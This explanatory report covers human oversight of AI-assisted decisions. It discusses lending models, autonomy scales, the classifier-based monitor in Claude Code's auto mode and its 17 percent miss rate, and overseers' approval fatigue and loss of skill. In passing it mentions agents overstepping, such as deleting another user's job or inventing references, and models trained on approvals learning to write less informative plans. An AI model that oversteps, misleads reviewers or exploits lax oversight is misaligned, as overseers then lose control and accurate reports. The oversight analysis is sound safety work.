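# Where human intervention belongs in AI-assisted decisions, from statistical scores to autonomous agents

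## What is delegated, and how a person can be involved

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person or an organisation leaves part of a decision to software but stays answerable for the result. The software may be a formula that adds up points for a loan applicant. It may also be an agent, a program built around a language model that plans a task, works on it for hours and acts on other computer systems. Banks, hospitals, courts and software firms use tools across this range.

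Designers, regulators and users disagree about how much a person should still do, partly because they often confuse presence with influence. A person is present when the procedure gives them a button to press or a form to sign, and has influence when what they do sometimes changes the outcome. A loan officer who signs every refusal the computer proposes is present but has no influence. Telling the two apart in a real system requires a fairly exact account of what the organisation has delegated, starting with what a decision consists of.

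### The parts of a decision

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, represents a decision as a table. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the example of someone wondering whether to live on a boat for a year. The rows are the available actions (go, or stay at home). The columns are states of the world that the chooser cannot control (the boat is seaworthy, or it isn't), and each cell holds the outcome of one action in one state. The chooser gives each state a probability *p* and each outcome a utility *u*, a number for how good it would be, and compares the actions by expected utility:

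EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(A, S₁) + p(S₂) · u(A, S₂) + …

Suppose there is an even chance that the boat is seaworthy, and the utilities are 200 for a year without storm damage, 20 for a year with it and 100 for staying at home. The expected utility of going is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the chooser should go. If the utility of a year with storm damage were −50 instead of 20, the expected utility of going would fall to 75, and the chooser should stay at home. The decision changes because storm damage would be worse, even though the boat is just as likely to be seaworthy.

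Thoma uses "uncertainty" for any case where the chooser is not sure what will follow. Some writers reserve "risk" for cases with known objective probabilities and "ignorance" for cases where the chooser cannot assign probabilities at all. A lender with records of millions of past loans faces something close to risk in that sense, but may be close to ignorance when an application comes from a kind of business that nobody has tried before.

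The table takes the utilities as given, but in practice somebody has to work them out. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds its model around that task. In the paper, "prediction" means information about which state will arise, and "judgment" means the work of finding out what each action would be worth in each state. The paper's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. If the bank knew whether the transaction was fraudulent, it would know what to do. When it is unsure, it needs to know how likely fraud is, how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer, and how bad it would be to pay a thief.

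Once the estimate and the weighing are done, the choice can be simple. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the common form as a threshold rule: intervene if R(X) > t, where R(X) is the risk for a case with characteristics X and t is a cut-off. The cut-off can come from a budget (a programme has forty places) or from comparing how bad a false alarm would be with how bad a miss would be. Whoever sets t has therefore done the weighing, possibly years before the case arrives.

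A decision has four parts: estimating what is likely, weighing how bad each possible error would be, choosing, and carrying out the choice, for example by making a payment or sending a letter. A tool can take over any of them. A fraud detector that only sends a probability to an analyst takes over the estimate. If it also applies a fixed cut-off, it makes the choice too, and if it is then connected to the payment system, it carries out that choice.

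Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do the weighing, but they also point out that people can do it in advance and encode the result. A self-driving car needs no judgment from its passenger because someone has already worked out what the car should do in each situation it can recognise. Programmers can also encode a default for situations the car cannot recognise, so the most complex cases do not automatically fall to people. Agrawal and colleagues guess that people will keep the situations that are too rare for anyone to have written a rule but recognisable enough for a person to judge. Their model does not include a tool that drafts the weighing itself, which a current language model will do if a user asks.

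Someone must also choose what to estimate. Liu and colleagues contrast a person's risk if nobody intervenes, E[Y(0) | X], with the difference an intervention would make, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. American courts use predictions of whether a defendant will miss court to decide both whom to detain and whom to assign to supervised release before trial. But the defendants most likely to miss court are not necessarily the ones supervision would help most. Lenders face a similar problem, since the chance that someone repays depends partly on the size of the instalments the lender asks for.

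### Decision levels and the position of a person

An organisation makes choices at four decision levels, each with its own estimate, weighing, choice and act. The top level covers goals and rules, such as how much loss is acceptable, who is eligible and what the law forbids. The second is the plan or method, meaning which information to gather, which model to use and in what order to proceed. The third is the verdict on one case, and the lowest is a single action, such as one email or one transfer.

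The levels differ greatly in how many cases they affect. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) notes that applying a scoring system to a few million cases costs a lender little more than applying it to a few hundred. A manager who raises the cut-off by ten points changes the decision for every applicant whose score falls between the old and new cut-offs, without looking at any of their applications.

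Some of the clearest definitions of human involvement come from campaigners against autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, classifies robots that select targets and use force as having a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Applied to decisions in general, a person is in the loop when the system cannot act without their approval, on the loop when they watch the system and can stop it, and out of the loop when the system runs without human involvement.

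Not everyone uses the words this way. In a follow-up, Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those of the US Defense Department and found that the department's "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both with and without a supervisor. *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines* (Dresp-Langley, 2021) nearly reverses the usual meanings. It uses "on the loop" when a person starts and controls every step, and "in the loop" when a person controls only some. Readers therefore learn little from a company's assurance that it keeps a human in the loop unless the company also says what that human must do and when.

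People debating autonomous weapons also recognised early that a human can be present without having much influence. *Losing Humanity* counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp.

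A description of human involvement has to state both the person's position and the level of decision it applies to. A bank's managers may be in the loop for lending rules, because they approve every change, while no one at the bank sees an individual application before the refusal goes out.

### One lender, four tools

Imagine a lender that handles loan applications with four different tools in turn. The arrangement in each row is one plausible choice among several.

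| Tool | Goals and rules | Plan or method | Verdict on one application | Single actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | Managers set the cut-off, within the law | Statisticians, often at an outside firm, choose the characteristics and fit the points | The computer compares the total with the cut-off | A clerk sends the letter and releases the money |
| Machine-learned default probability | Managers set two cut-offs, within the law | Data scientists choose the data, the outcome and the algorithm | The computer decides clear cases; a loan officer decides those in between | The loan system sends the letter and releases the money |
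| Generative model that writes a credit memo | Managers write a credit policy | A loan officer picks the documents and the questions | The loan officer | A clerk sends the letter and releases the money |
| Agent | Managers write a credit policy and set spending limits | The agent plans which documents to ask for and what to check | The agent, while a loan officer watches and can stop it | The agent writes to applicants, queries databases and releases the money |

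**The points score** is a statistical tool that uses a fixed formula or simple fitted model to turn a few inputs into a number. As the Federal Reserve describes the process, the builder takes a sample of past accounts, traditionally including at least 1,500 that went bad, and looks for the characteristics that best predict repayment. A typical model keeps eight to fifteen of them. The builder divides continuous characteristics into ranges. For example, the share of a credit limit in use might be divided into "below 50 percent", "50 to 90" and "above 90". A regression on the logarithm of the odds of default then determines the points for each range, and an applicant's score is the sum of their points.

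Anyone with the points sheet and the file can redo that sum and see where the applicant lost points. A high score on one item can make up for a low score on another, whereas a loan officer who works through a list of requirements may reject the applicant at the first one they fail. But an officer who reads the file may also notice a mistake in the credit record, which the formula would count like any other entry.

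Who makes the decision is less obvious when one company computes the credit score and another lends the money. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned scores from the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU, the European Union's highest court, held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. On that view, a lender's staff can be formally in charge of a decision that the agency's formula has in substance already determined.

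**The default probability** comes from a predictive model, a machine-learned system that outputs a probability or a class for one case. The line between predictive models and statistical tools is not sharp, since a regression can also output a probability. In practice, they differ in how much of the calculation a reviewer can follow. *MYBank's gender-driven approach to lending* (2020), a case study by the IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, reports that the Chinese online bank MYbank assesses applicants on more than 3,000 variables. No loan officer can retrace a calculation of that size. A reviewer can still check whether the inputs for one applicant are true, and can test the model over many applicants by checking whether about one in twenty of those with a predicted default risk of 5 percent defaulted.

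Much of the human choice has moved to the method level, where it is easy to miss. The most common American credit scores rank people by the likelihood of a serious delinquency in the next 18 to 24 months, so they do not predict a delinquency in year five. Liu and colleagues describe hospitals and insurers that wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but predicted patients' future costs instead, because billing records were at hand. A doctor reviewing one patient's score has no particular reason to notice this substitution.

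**The credit memo** comes from a generative model, a system that produces open-ended text, code or plans, including reasons for a recommendation. Lenders can use it for loan applications that scores never handled well. In 2007 the Federal Reserve described case-by-case human assessment as the only practical approach for large business loans, because they tend to be unique and complex. A generative model can read the accounts, business plan and correspondence, and draft a memo of several pages that ends in "approve" or "decline".

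The loan officer can check each factual sentence against the documents and dispute the reasoning. Omissions are harder to catch, because finding them requires reading the documents the memo was meant to spare the officer from reading. Unlike the points sheet, the memo's stated reasons are themselves model output and may not describe how the model reached its recommendation. Powell (2026) writes in *The 7 levels of AI* that a language model can give a range of outputs to a single query. An officer who runs the same file twice may therefore get two different memos.

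The US Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* sets out statistical conditions for a sound credit scoring system and labels every other way of evaluating applicants "judgmental". Under that definition, a language model that had not met the conditions would be a judgmental system even if no person exercised any judgment.

**The agent** is a generative model with tools that let it take actions in several steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents more broadly, as compound software systems that include at least one AI model and act within an environment. The agent leaves behind a changed state of affairs and a log. A reviewer can accept, edit or reject the agent's plan before work starts (plan review), accept or refuse a single step before it runs (action approval), or read the log afterwards, when the agent may already have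 spent money.

A crude test for delegation is whether a system's output takes effect without anyone else choosing. An agent that releases a loan meets this test however it arrived at the answer. Powell maintains that language models cannot "make" decisions, because choosing the best option by some metric requires optimisation, which is a different technology. That argument concerns what makes a choice good, which matters less for delegation.

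### What a tool can do and what it may do

A more advanced tool can come with more human involvement than a simpler one. The generative model in the table's third row is far more versatile than the points score, yet it only drafts, while the points score refuses applicants with no person in the loop. Regulation B's definition of credit scoring allows for both arrangements, since a system may determine whether an applicant is creditworthy "alone or in conjunction with" an evaluation of further information.

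Some lenders already automate much of their decision-making without an agent. MYbank describes its process as "3-1-0": three minutes to apply, one second to approve, zero human interactions. The American lending platform Upstart stated in 2026 that more than 90 percent of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. That statement covers only Upstart's own staff, and its partner banks may still be involved, including by setting rules.

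Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, so a developer can vary it while holding the model, its tools and its surroundings fixed. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which in practice depends heavily on the tools an agent can use. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The lender can limit an agent's agency by withholding access to the payment system, or limit its autonomy by granting access but requiring approval for each payment.

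Others tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, presents Feng and colleagues alongside a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy come with greater capability. It also observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which would blur the distinction even for people who accept it. Capability does limit the sensible options, since an agent that misreads payslips should not be approving loans alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework, therefore sets a maximum level of autonomy for each level of capability. That seems the better formulation, because somebody still has to decide how much autonomy to allow within the limit.

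Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI system. A user's approval is therefore not always a human safeguard. If the lender's agent hands document checks to a second agent and must approve the second agent's plan, no person takes part in that approval.

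## Scales of autonomy and the tools each level needs

To limit autonomy, a developer or regulator needs names for its possible levels. Many current schemes derive from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how a person could remotely direct an undersea vehicle equipped with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot of the time could do the work alone. Much of the report concerns supervisory control, an arrangement between these extremes in which a person gives an order, the computer carries it out for a short stretch, and the person watches and steps in when necessary.

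### Ten levels, then four stages

Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of work from 1 to 10:

1. The computer gives no help, so the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer waits a limited time for a veto, then acts.
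7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only when asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and does everything without regard to the person.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the system does when a person doesn't respond. If a loan officer goes to lunch, a level 5 system does nothing until she returns, while a level 6 system releases the money. She is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards she can no longer prevent an action, and the levels differ mainly in what she learns about it.

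Before such scales, designers usually assigned each task entirely to a person or to a machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload (1999)* justifies the middle levels by reasoning that an operator who still takes part in the work should have better situation awareness (a grasp of what is going on and what it implies) and perform better than one whom the automation has left out of it.

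All ten levels concern options, choices and actions, so they leave out who collected the information. The scale also omits some ordinary arrangements. With the lender's points score, the computer makes the choice and a clerk carries it out. No level fits this, because the person chooses at levels 2 to 4 and the computer carries out the choice from level 5 upwards.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave a separate level of automation to each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Separate levels let us describe the points score as fully automated in selecting the decision and not automated in carrying it out. A generative model that drafts a credit memo automates much of the analysis, recommends one option and leaves the action to a clerk.

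This correction matters because heavy automation early in a process can leave a person with little real say in a later decision. A loan officer who makes every decision herself but reads only the memo appears to be in charge on the 1978 scale. Using four settings reveals her dependence on the software at the analysis stage. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the settings carefully because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

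The four stages do not quite match the parts of a decision described earlier. They split estimation in two and have no separate stage for weighing how bad each error would be. Two banks could therefore have the same four settings even if managers choose the cut-off at one and software chooses it at the other.

In every setting, the person needs to know what the machine is doing. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, calls for systems that keep users informed of their operating mode, intent, function and output, and that report failures or degraded performance.

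### Five roles for the user of an agent

The ten levels do not separate some of the ways a user can take part in an agent's work, such as rewriting its plan or taking over halfway through. Feng and colleagues therefore order agents by the user's role, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5.

| Level and role | The user's task | Required controls | Tooling | Open design question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
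| 1. Operator | Plans and runs the work, and calls on the agent for parts of it | The user manages the plan; the agent acts only on request or after approval | Suggestions and summaries on demand | How much short-term planning should the agent do, and how can it spot a choice that depends on the user's preferences? |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | Plan editor, shared document, takeover control | How should the two divide tasks and hand them over? |
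| 3. Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Feedback forms, comments on drafts, pause and rerun | When should the agent ask, and how can it get useful answers? |
| 4. Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests; conditions that the user can set | Approval settings, prompts for passwords | How can designers prevent rubber-stamping, and how can the agent recognise a consequential action? |
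| 5. Observer | Watches, and stops the agent in an emergency | Emergency off switch | Activity log, monitoring display | What should the user see, and what happens after a shutdown? |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since late 2022. An operator does the research herself, and the agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine and code when she opens a code editor. A collaborator starts by editing a plan that the agent has drafted. She keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis for herself and leaves the reading to the agent. If the agent starts inventing references, she takes over the reading.

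A consultant has no such takeover control and works only through messages and comments. She can tell the agent that she wants no data analysis until she has seen the research questions, for example, and the agent will revise its plan. At the next level, the agent shows an approver its plan without asking for feedback. She lists in advance the actions that need her consent, such as logins, and the agent interrupts her only for those and for obstacles it cannot get past. An observer gets a finished report and a log, and her only control is a switch that stops everything.

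A user who moves from consultant to approver is less involved and has a say over different decisions. Consultants influence the plan and leave most individual actions to the agent. Approvers give up that influence but can still accept or reject certain actions. In the example, the agent might ask the user, as a consultant, what she wants from the final document. If she is an approver, the agent picks a casual format with bullet points and asks her to confirm it, so she can say no, but only to an option the agent has already chosen.

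The best role depends on the work. Feng and colleagues suggest the operator role for high-stakes tasks that need expertise, the collaborator role where users want to learn or keep a skill, and the approver role where there are many low-stakes decisions. They find the observer role hard to justify except in closed test environments or for tasks so complex that a user's interventions would introduce errors.

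These controls help little if users do not know when to use them. *Defining AI Agents* cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it, which the researchers called "prompt gambling". A shared view of progress would help users recognize when to take over, and a preview of the planned work would make them less hesitant to type a request.

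An approver's control depends on the agent's ability to recognise a consequential action. If the agent misses one that she did not list beforehand, she receives no request for it, however carefully she reads the others. An off switch can leave an action half finished. If an officer stops a lender's agent after it has released half of a loan, someone must work out from the log what the agent has done and finish or reverse it.

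### Starting from the person's share

The Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks by how much human involvement they need, so higher levels mean less autonomy for the agent. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to perform best. At H3 the person and the agent are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent cannot complete the task without human input, and at H5 it cannot function without a person's continuous involvement.

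Shao and colleagues contrast their scale with the levels used for self-driving cars, which they call "AI-first". They recommend automation for tasks at H1 and H2 and augmentation, in which AI improves what a person can do, for the rest. A designer could use their scale, which describes a task, alongside the five user roles, which describe an agent. If a bank's analysts rate judging a borrower's risk as H3, an agent that only asks them to approve its finished verdict is probably wrong for the task.

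The definitions mix how much a person does with how well the work turns out. Placing a task at H3 requires comparing how well the person and agent do together with how well each does alone. H4 requires only that the agent needs some human input, which could be just a password, so a task can qualify even if the person has no influence on the quality of the result.

Raters also struggle to apply the levels consistently. When Shao and colleagues had AI experts judge which level was feasible for each task, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

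### Letting software handle routine approvals

People who must approve every command will soon stop reading them closely. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests and calls the resulting inattention approval fatigue. Most of the commands may well be harmless, so the high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. If so, asking about each harmless command wastes attention that users will need for the dangerous ones.

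In auto mode, software replaces most of those requests. A proposed action goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with narrow types of action that the user has already allowed. Edits inside the project folder pass too, because version control, which keeps a history of changes, lets the user review them later.
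2. A classifier, here a language model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block", examines everything else. It first makes a quick and deliberately suspicious yes-or-no judgment. Only the actions it flags get a slower examination with written reasoning.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and the user decides. If the agent is running without a screen on which to ask anyone, the process ends.

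The classifier compares the proposed action with what the user requested. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that it evaluates only the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that deletion because the job might have belonged to someone else.

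Users can customise which systems the classifier trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. Much of their work therefore shifts from approving single actions to setting rules. An engineer can specify once that a storage account belongs to her company, and then does not have to approve each file sent there.

A lender could divide up an agent's actions in a similar way. A fixed rule would allow it to read an applicant's documents, routine payments would go to the classifier, and every payment above a certain amount would go to an officer, whatever the classifier's result. Anthropic reports that its own check missed 17 percent of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, and does not recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

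The check also covers agents that delegate to other agents. Inside the second agent, the first agent's instruction looks just like a user's request. The classifier therefore examines the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with what a person asked for. It then reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

### The case against a single ladder

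Auto mode fits the ten levels of 1978 poorly because the agent waits for approval from another program. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that the scale itself is the problem, since a single line from human control to automation makes any increase in automation look like a loss of human control. He plots the two separately. Elevators and cameras combine high automation with high human control. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated and leave no time for human control, a piano offers much control and little automation, and a mousetrap has little of either.

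For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim high on both axes. He thinks the ladder leads designers to treat full automation as the natural goal, and that the four-stage model did not change this. The US Defense Science Board had already criticised levels of autonomy in 2012, calling them attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

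Shneiderman's objection works against a scale that gives a whole device one level of autonomy, but much less clearly against one that gives each function its own level. In his camera example, the photographer and the camera can both have a great deal of control because they control different things. The photographer chooses the subject and the moment, and the camera sets the focus and exposure. But for exposure alone, giving the camera more control still leaves the photographer with less.

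People who separate the dimensions of autonomy are often tempted to put them back on a single scale. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's power to carry out a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start new ones, and to change how the team works together, then arranges these four powers into five levels. Four yes-or-no powers allow sixteen combinations, but the five levels use only four of them, so an agent that may break up its task but may not start a new one doesn't fit any level.

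Their comparison with the 1978 scale shows that the older levels don't distinguish agents that only execute assigned tasks from agents that start tasks of their own. Level 6, which gives a person limited time to object, can apply to both. The person's job is very different with the second kind of agent, because she may have to judge work that nobody requested.

A more damaging objection is that levels do not predict how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which had pooled 18 experiments and supported using levels for prediction. Only four of the experiments had participants other than students. They combined those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear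 plant operators and compared the level of automation with routine performance. The correlation was zero in three experiments, strongly negative (−0.816) in one and perfectly positive in one.

Five experiments are not many, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method they adopted from the meta-analysis to produce these correlations. They also accept that levels may predict performance in simple work. But a designer of a control room or a lending agent wants to know what happens when experienced people do complicated work, and the evidence on that is inconsistent.

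Some industries have tried levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA report on airlines that wrote fixed levels into their policies for pilots. Several later concluded that the levels assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", since pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently and in different combinations. These airlines then let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

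David Kaber, who defends the use of levels and whose article prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, agreed that predictions based on levels had been imprecise and unreliable. He wanted finer levels and argued that designers should keep a handy tool until someone offers a better one. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a faulty concept, and that trusting it may even slow the search for an alternative.

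Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the four-stage model he helped create and argues that simplifying parts of it and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan was less hopeful. EE World Online's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that designing large systems will remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

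In recent work, Feng and colleagues write that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent, and Shao and colleagues include a similar warning about their own scale. The warnings are sensible, but a product manager who sees levels numbered 1 to 5 will probably still want to reach 5. Levels remain useful for describing what a system may do, but there is much less reason to use them to forecast how its users will behave.

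### Overseers who lose practice

A level of autonomy also describes the user as if her abilities stayed the same over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared she is for the rare moment when she has to step in.

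Mitchell and colleagues think that agents make this worse in several ways. The user wants her task done but must also police the agent doing it. She has to follow a long stream of plans, commands and results that appears faster than she can read. Most of the agent's requests are routine, so she approves them by habit, and people do not easily switch from habit to careful analysis mid-task. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes.

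Training could reinforce the problem. Developers often treat human approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will produce a model that writes smoother and less informative plans. This can happen unintentionally whenever a developer rewards approval instead of correct, well-examined work.

The evidence for the argument is uneven. It comes from older kinds of automation, a brain-activity study of people writing essays with language models, and programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. The most relevant study that Mitchell and colleagues cite followed experienced developers supervising coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they do not show that the developers'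 skills had declined. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on that decline, which for now is a plausible hypothesis for agents and better supported for other technologies.

Proposed remedies cover both the design of agents and the organisation of work. Some make the user think before she sees an answer. A loan officer would record her own verdict before opening the agent's memo, so that the memo doesn't anchor her judgment and the two can be compared later. At an important approval, the screen could prompt her to state what evidence would change her mind, or show several courses of action instead of one to accept or reject.

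Other remedies reserve the officer's attention for cases that need it. The organisation specifies which actions require consent, and software checks whatever needs no judgment. The agent can also finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that she can see how they relate. This works for draft documents and code but badly for payments, which have already been sent by the time she reviews them.

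The organisation can also test whether oversight is working. A supervisor might notice that officers spend less and less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. She might also plant known errors in the agent's output, see who catches them, and offer a break or retraining to those who don't. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that staff may change their behaviour to score well once they know what is being measured. For example, an officer could leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

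The remaining proposals concern the job itself. Officers would regularly assess some applications without AI, take breaks, and rotate between tasks. The person who approves a loan should not gain from the approval, and her employer should not judge her by the number of files she clears. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study, also treats the quality of the job as a design goal. It recommends work that uses a variety of skills, has some meaning for the overseer, and gives her feedback on how well she is doing. Few approval screens offer such feedback, so an officer who clicks "approve" may never hear whether she was right.

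Some of the remedies conflict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks to reduce fatigue, but each approval that software takes over gives the user one less chance to practice. When auto mode prompts a user to step in after three blocked actions, she faces an unusual problem in a session she may not have followed for an hour. Extra friction keeps her more alert, but users may prefer systems without it.

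Mitchell and colleagues also consider whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. They partly accept the argument that better tools would solve the problem, but they think an explanation helps only a person who still has the time and skill to examine it, and that no interface can correct a job that rewards speed.

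### What a level leaves open

Feng and colleagues would like independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. A new tool or environment would require a new certificate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it alone on a set of tasks. If it fell short of a target score, a user would give approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reached the target. The least involvement needed to reach the target would determine the agent's level.

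This test measures autonomy more directly than a capability benchmark does, but it can give the same result for very different agents. An agent may fall short when working alone because it makes mistakes or because its developer has made it wait for permission, and a certifier would have to read the logs to find out which.

A lower level of autonomy does not guarantee lower risk. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs a user to click "approve" first. If the second agent needs only that click to achieve the same result, the two are about equally risky. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue for AI applications, requires a developer to choose one of four levels, from human control to human out of the loop, specify what that level means in practice, and explain why it is appropriate.

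Even a good explanation describes only how a system is designed. Two banks could buy the same agent, give their officers the same approval screen and receive the same certificate. Officers at one bank might stop most of the bad payments, while officers at the other might be approving every payment by mid-afternoon. To tell the banks apart, an examiner would need to know which payments the officers refused and how often they were right.

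## A cost model for choosing which cases go to a person

A bank has to decide which loans and payments to show its officers before it can find out whether they stop the right ones. As a starting point, it can use a simple cost model, comparing the likely cost of the tool's mistakes on a case with the cost of having a person review it. If the review would cost less, the system refers the case, which means passing it to a person instead of deciding it.

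### Chow's rule

The comparison goes back to research on machines that recognise characters. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied how such a machine should make its decisions. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for when the machine should decline to answer, which engineers call the reject option.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and that the probability that "yes" is right is p. Every wrong answer costs 1, and every rejection costs c. Answering "yes" then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and answering "no" has an expected cost of p. The machine should give the answer with the lower expected cost, unless that cost is more than c, in which case it should reject the case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if p is above 0.8, "no"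 if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. It doesn't have to distinguish a p of 0.88 from one of 0.96, because the answer is "yes" either way.

Chow also showed that the rejection rate determines the error rate. A case at the edge of the rejected range has a chance c of being decided wrongly, so widening the range slightly prevents c errors for each extra rejection. If the probabilities are accurate, adding up these steps gives the error rate without anyone checking the answers.

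A lender has to adapt Chow's rule to account for errors that differ in cost, and for the time and mistakes of the person who reviews the cases the model rejects. The cost of a rejection may therefore vary between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that allows this.

### The lender's referral band

Suppose that a default costs the lender $10,000 and refusing a good borrower costs it $1,000 in lost profit. These figures, like the others in the lender example, are only illustrative. If p is now the probability of default, approving the loan has an expected error cost of 10,000p and refusing it has one of 1,000(1 − p). The tool picks the cheaper option, so its expected error cost is

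a(p) = min(10,000p, 1,000(1 − p)).

Approving and refusing have the same expected cost at p = 1/11, or about 0.091. The tool approves applicants below that threshold and refuses those above it. The expected error cost is highest at the threshold, where it reaches $909 per case. At p = 0.5 repayment is most uncertain, but the expected error cost is only $500 because the tool refuses the applicant, which avoids the larger loss from a default.

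Suppose a loan officer's review costs $50 and her mistakes cost an average of $400 per referred case. Referral saves money when a(p) is above $450. On the approval side, this means 10,000p > 450, so p must be above 0.045. On the refusal side, it means 1,000(1 − p) > 450, so p must be below 0.55. The computer should send applicants with p between 0.045 and 0.55 to the officer, approve those below that range and refuse those above it.

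Much of the band lies above the approval threshold, where the officer's job is to find good borrowers whom the tool would refuse. An applicant with p = 0.3 will probably repay, and the tool refuses him only because a default costs ten times as much as a lost customer.

If the officers can't review every case in the band, the lender should drop cases near the band's edges first, because review saves $459 at the threshold and almost nothing at p = 0.046. Adding $200 to the cost of each review to account for the officers' limited time would narrow the band to between 0.065 and 0.35.

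### A reviewer who copies the tool

The calculation so far assumes that the officer judges every referred case herself. Suppose instead that she copies the tool's choice with probability r. This is deference, meaning that a person adopts the system's choice without an independent judgment. When she defers, the lender pays for her time and gets the tool's error cost anyway. The expected cost of a referral becomes 50 + r·a + (1 − r)·400, and referral pays only if

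(1 − r)(a − 400) > 50.

| Deference r | Refer if a is above | Referral band for p | Saving per case at p = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $450 | 0.045 to 0.55 | $459 |
| 0.5 | $500 | 0.05 to 0.50 | $205 |
| 0.8 | $650 | 0.065 to 0.35 | $52 |
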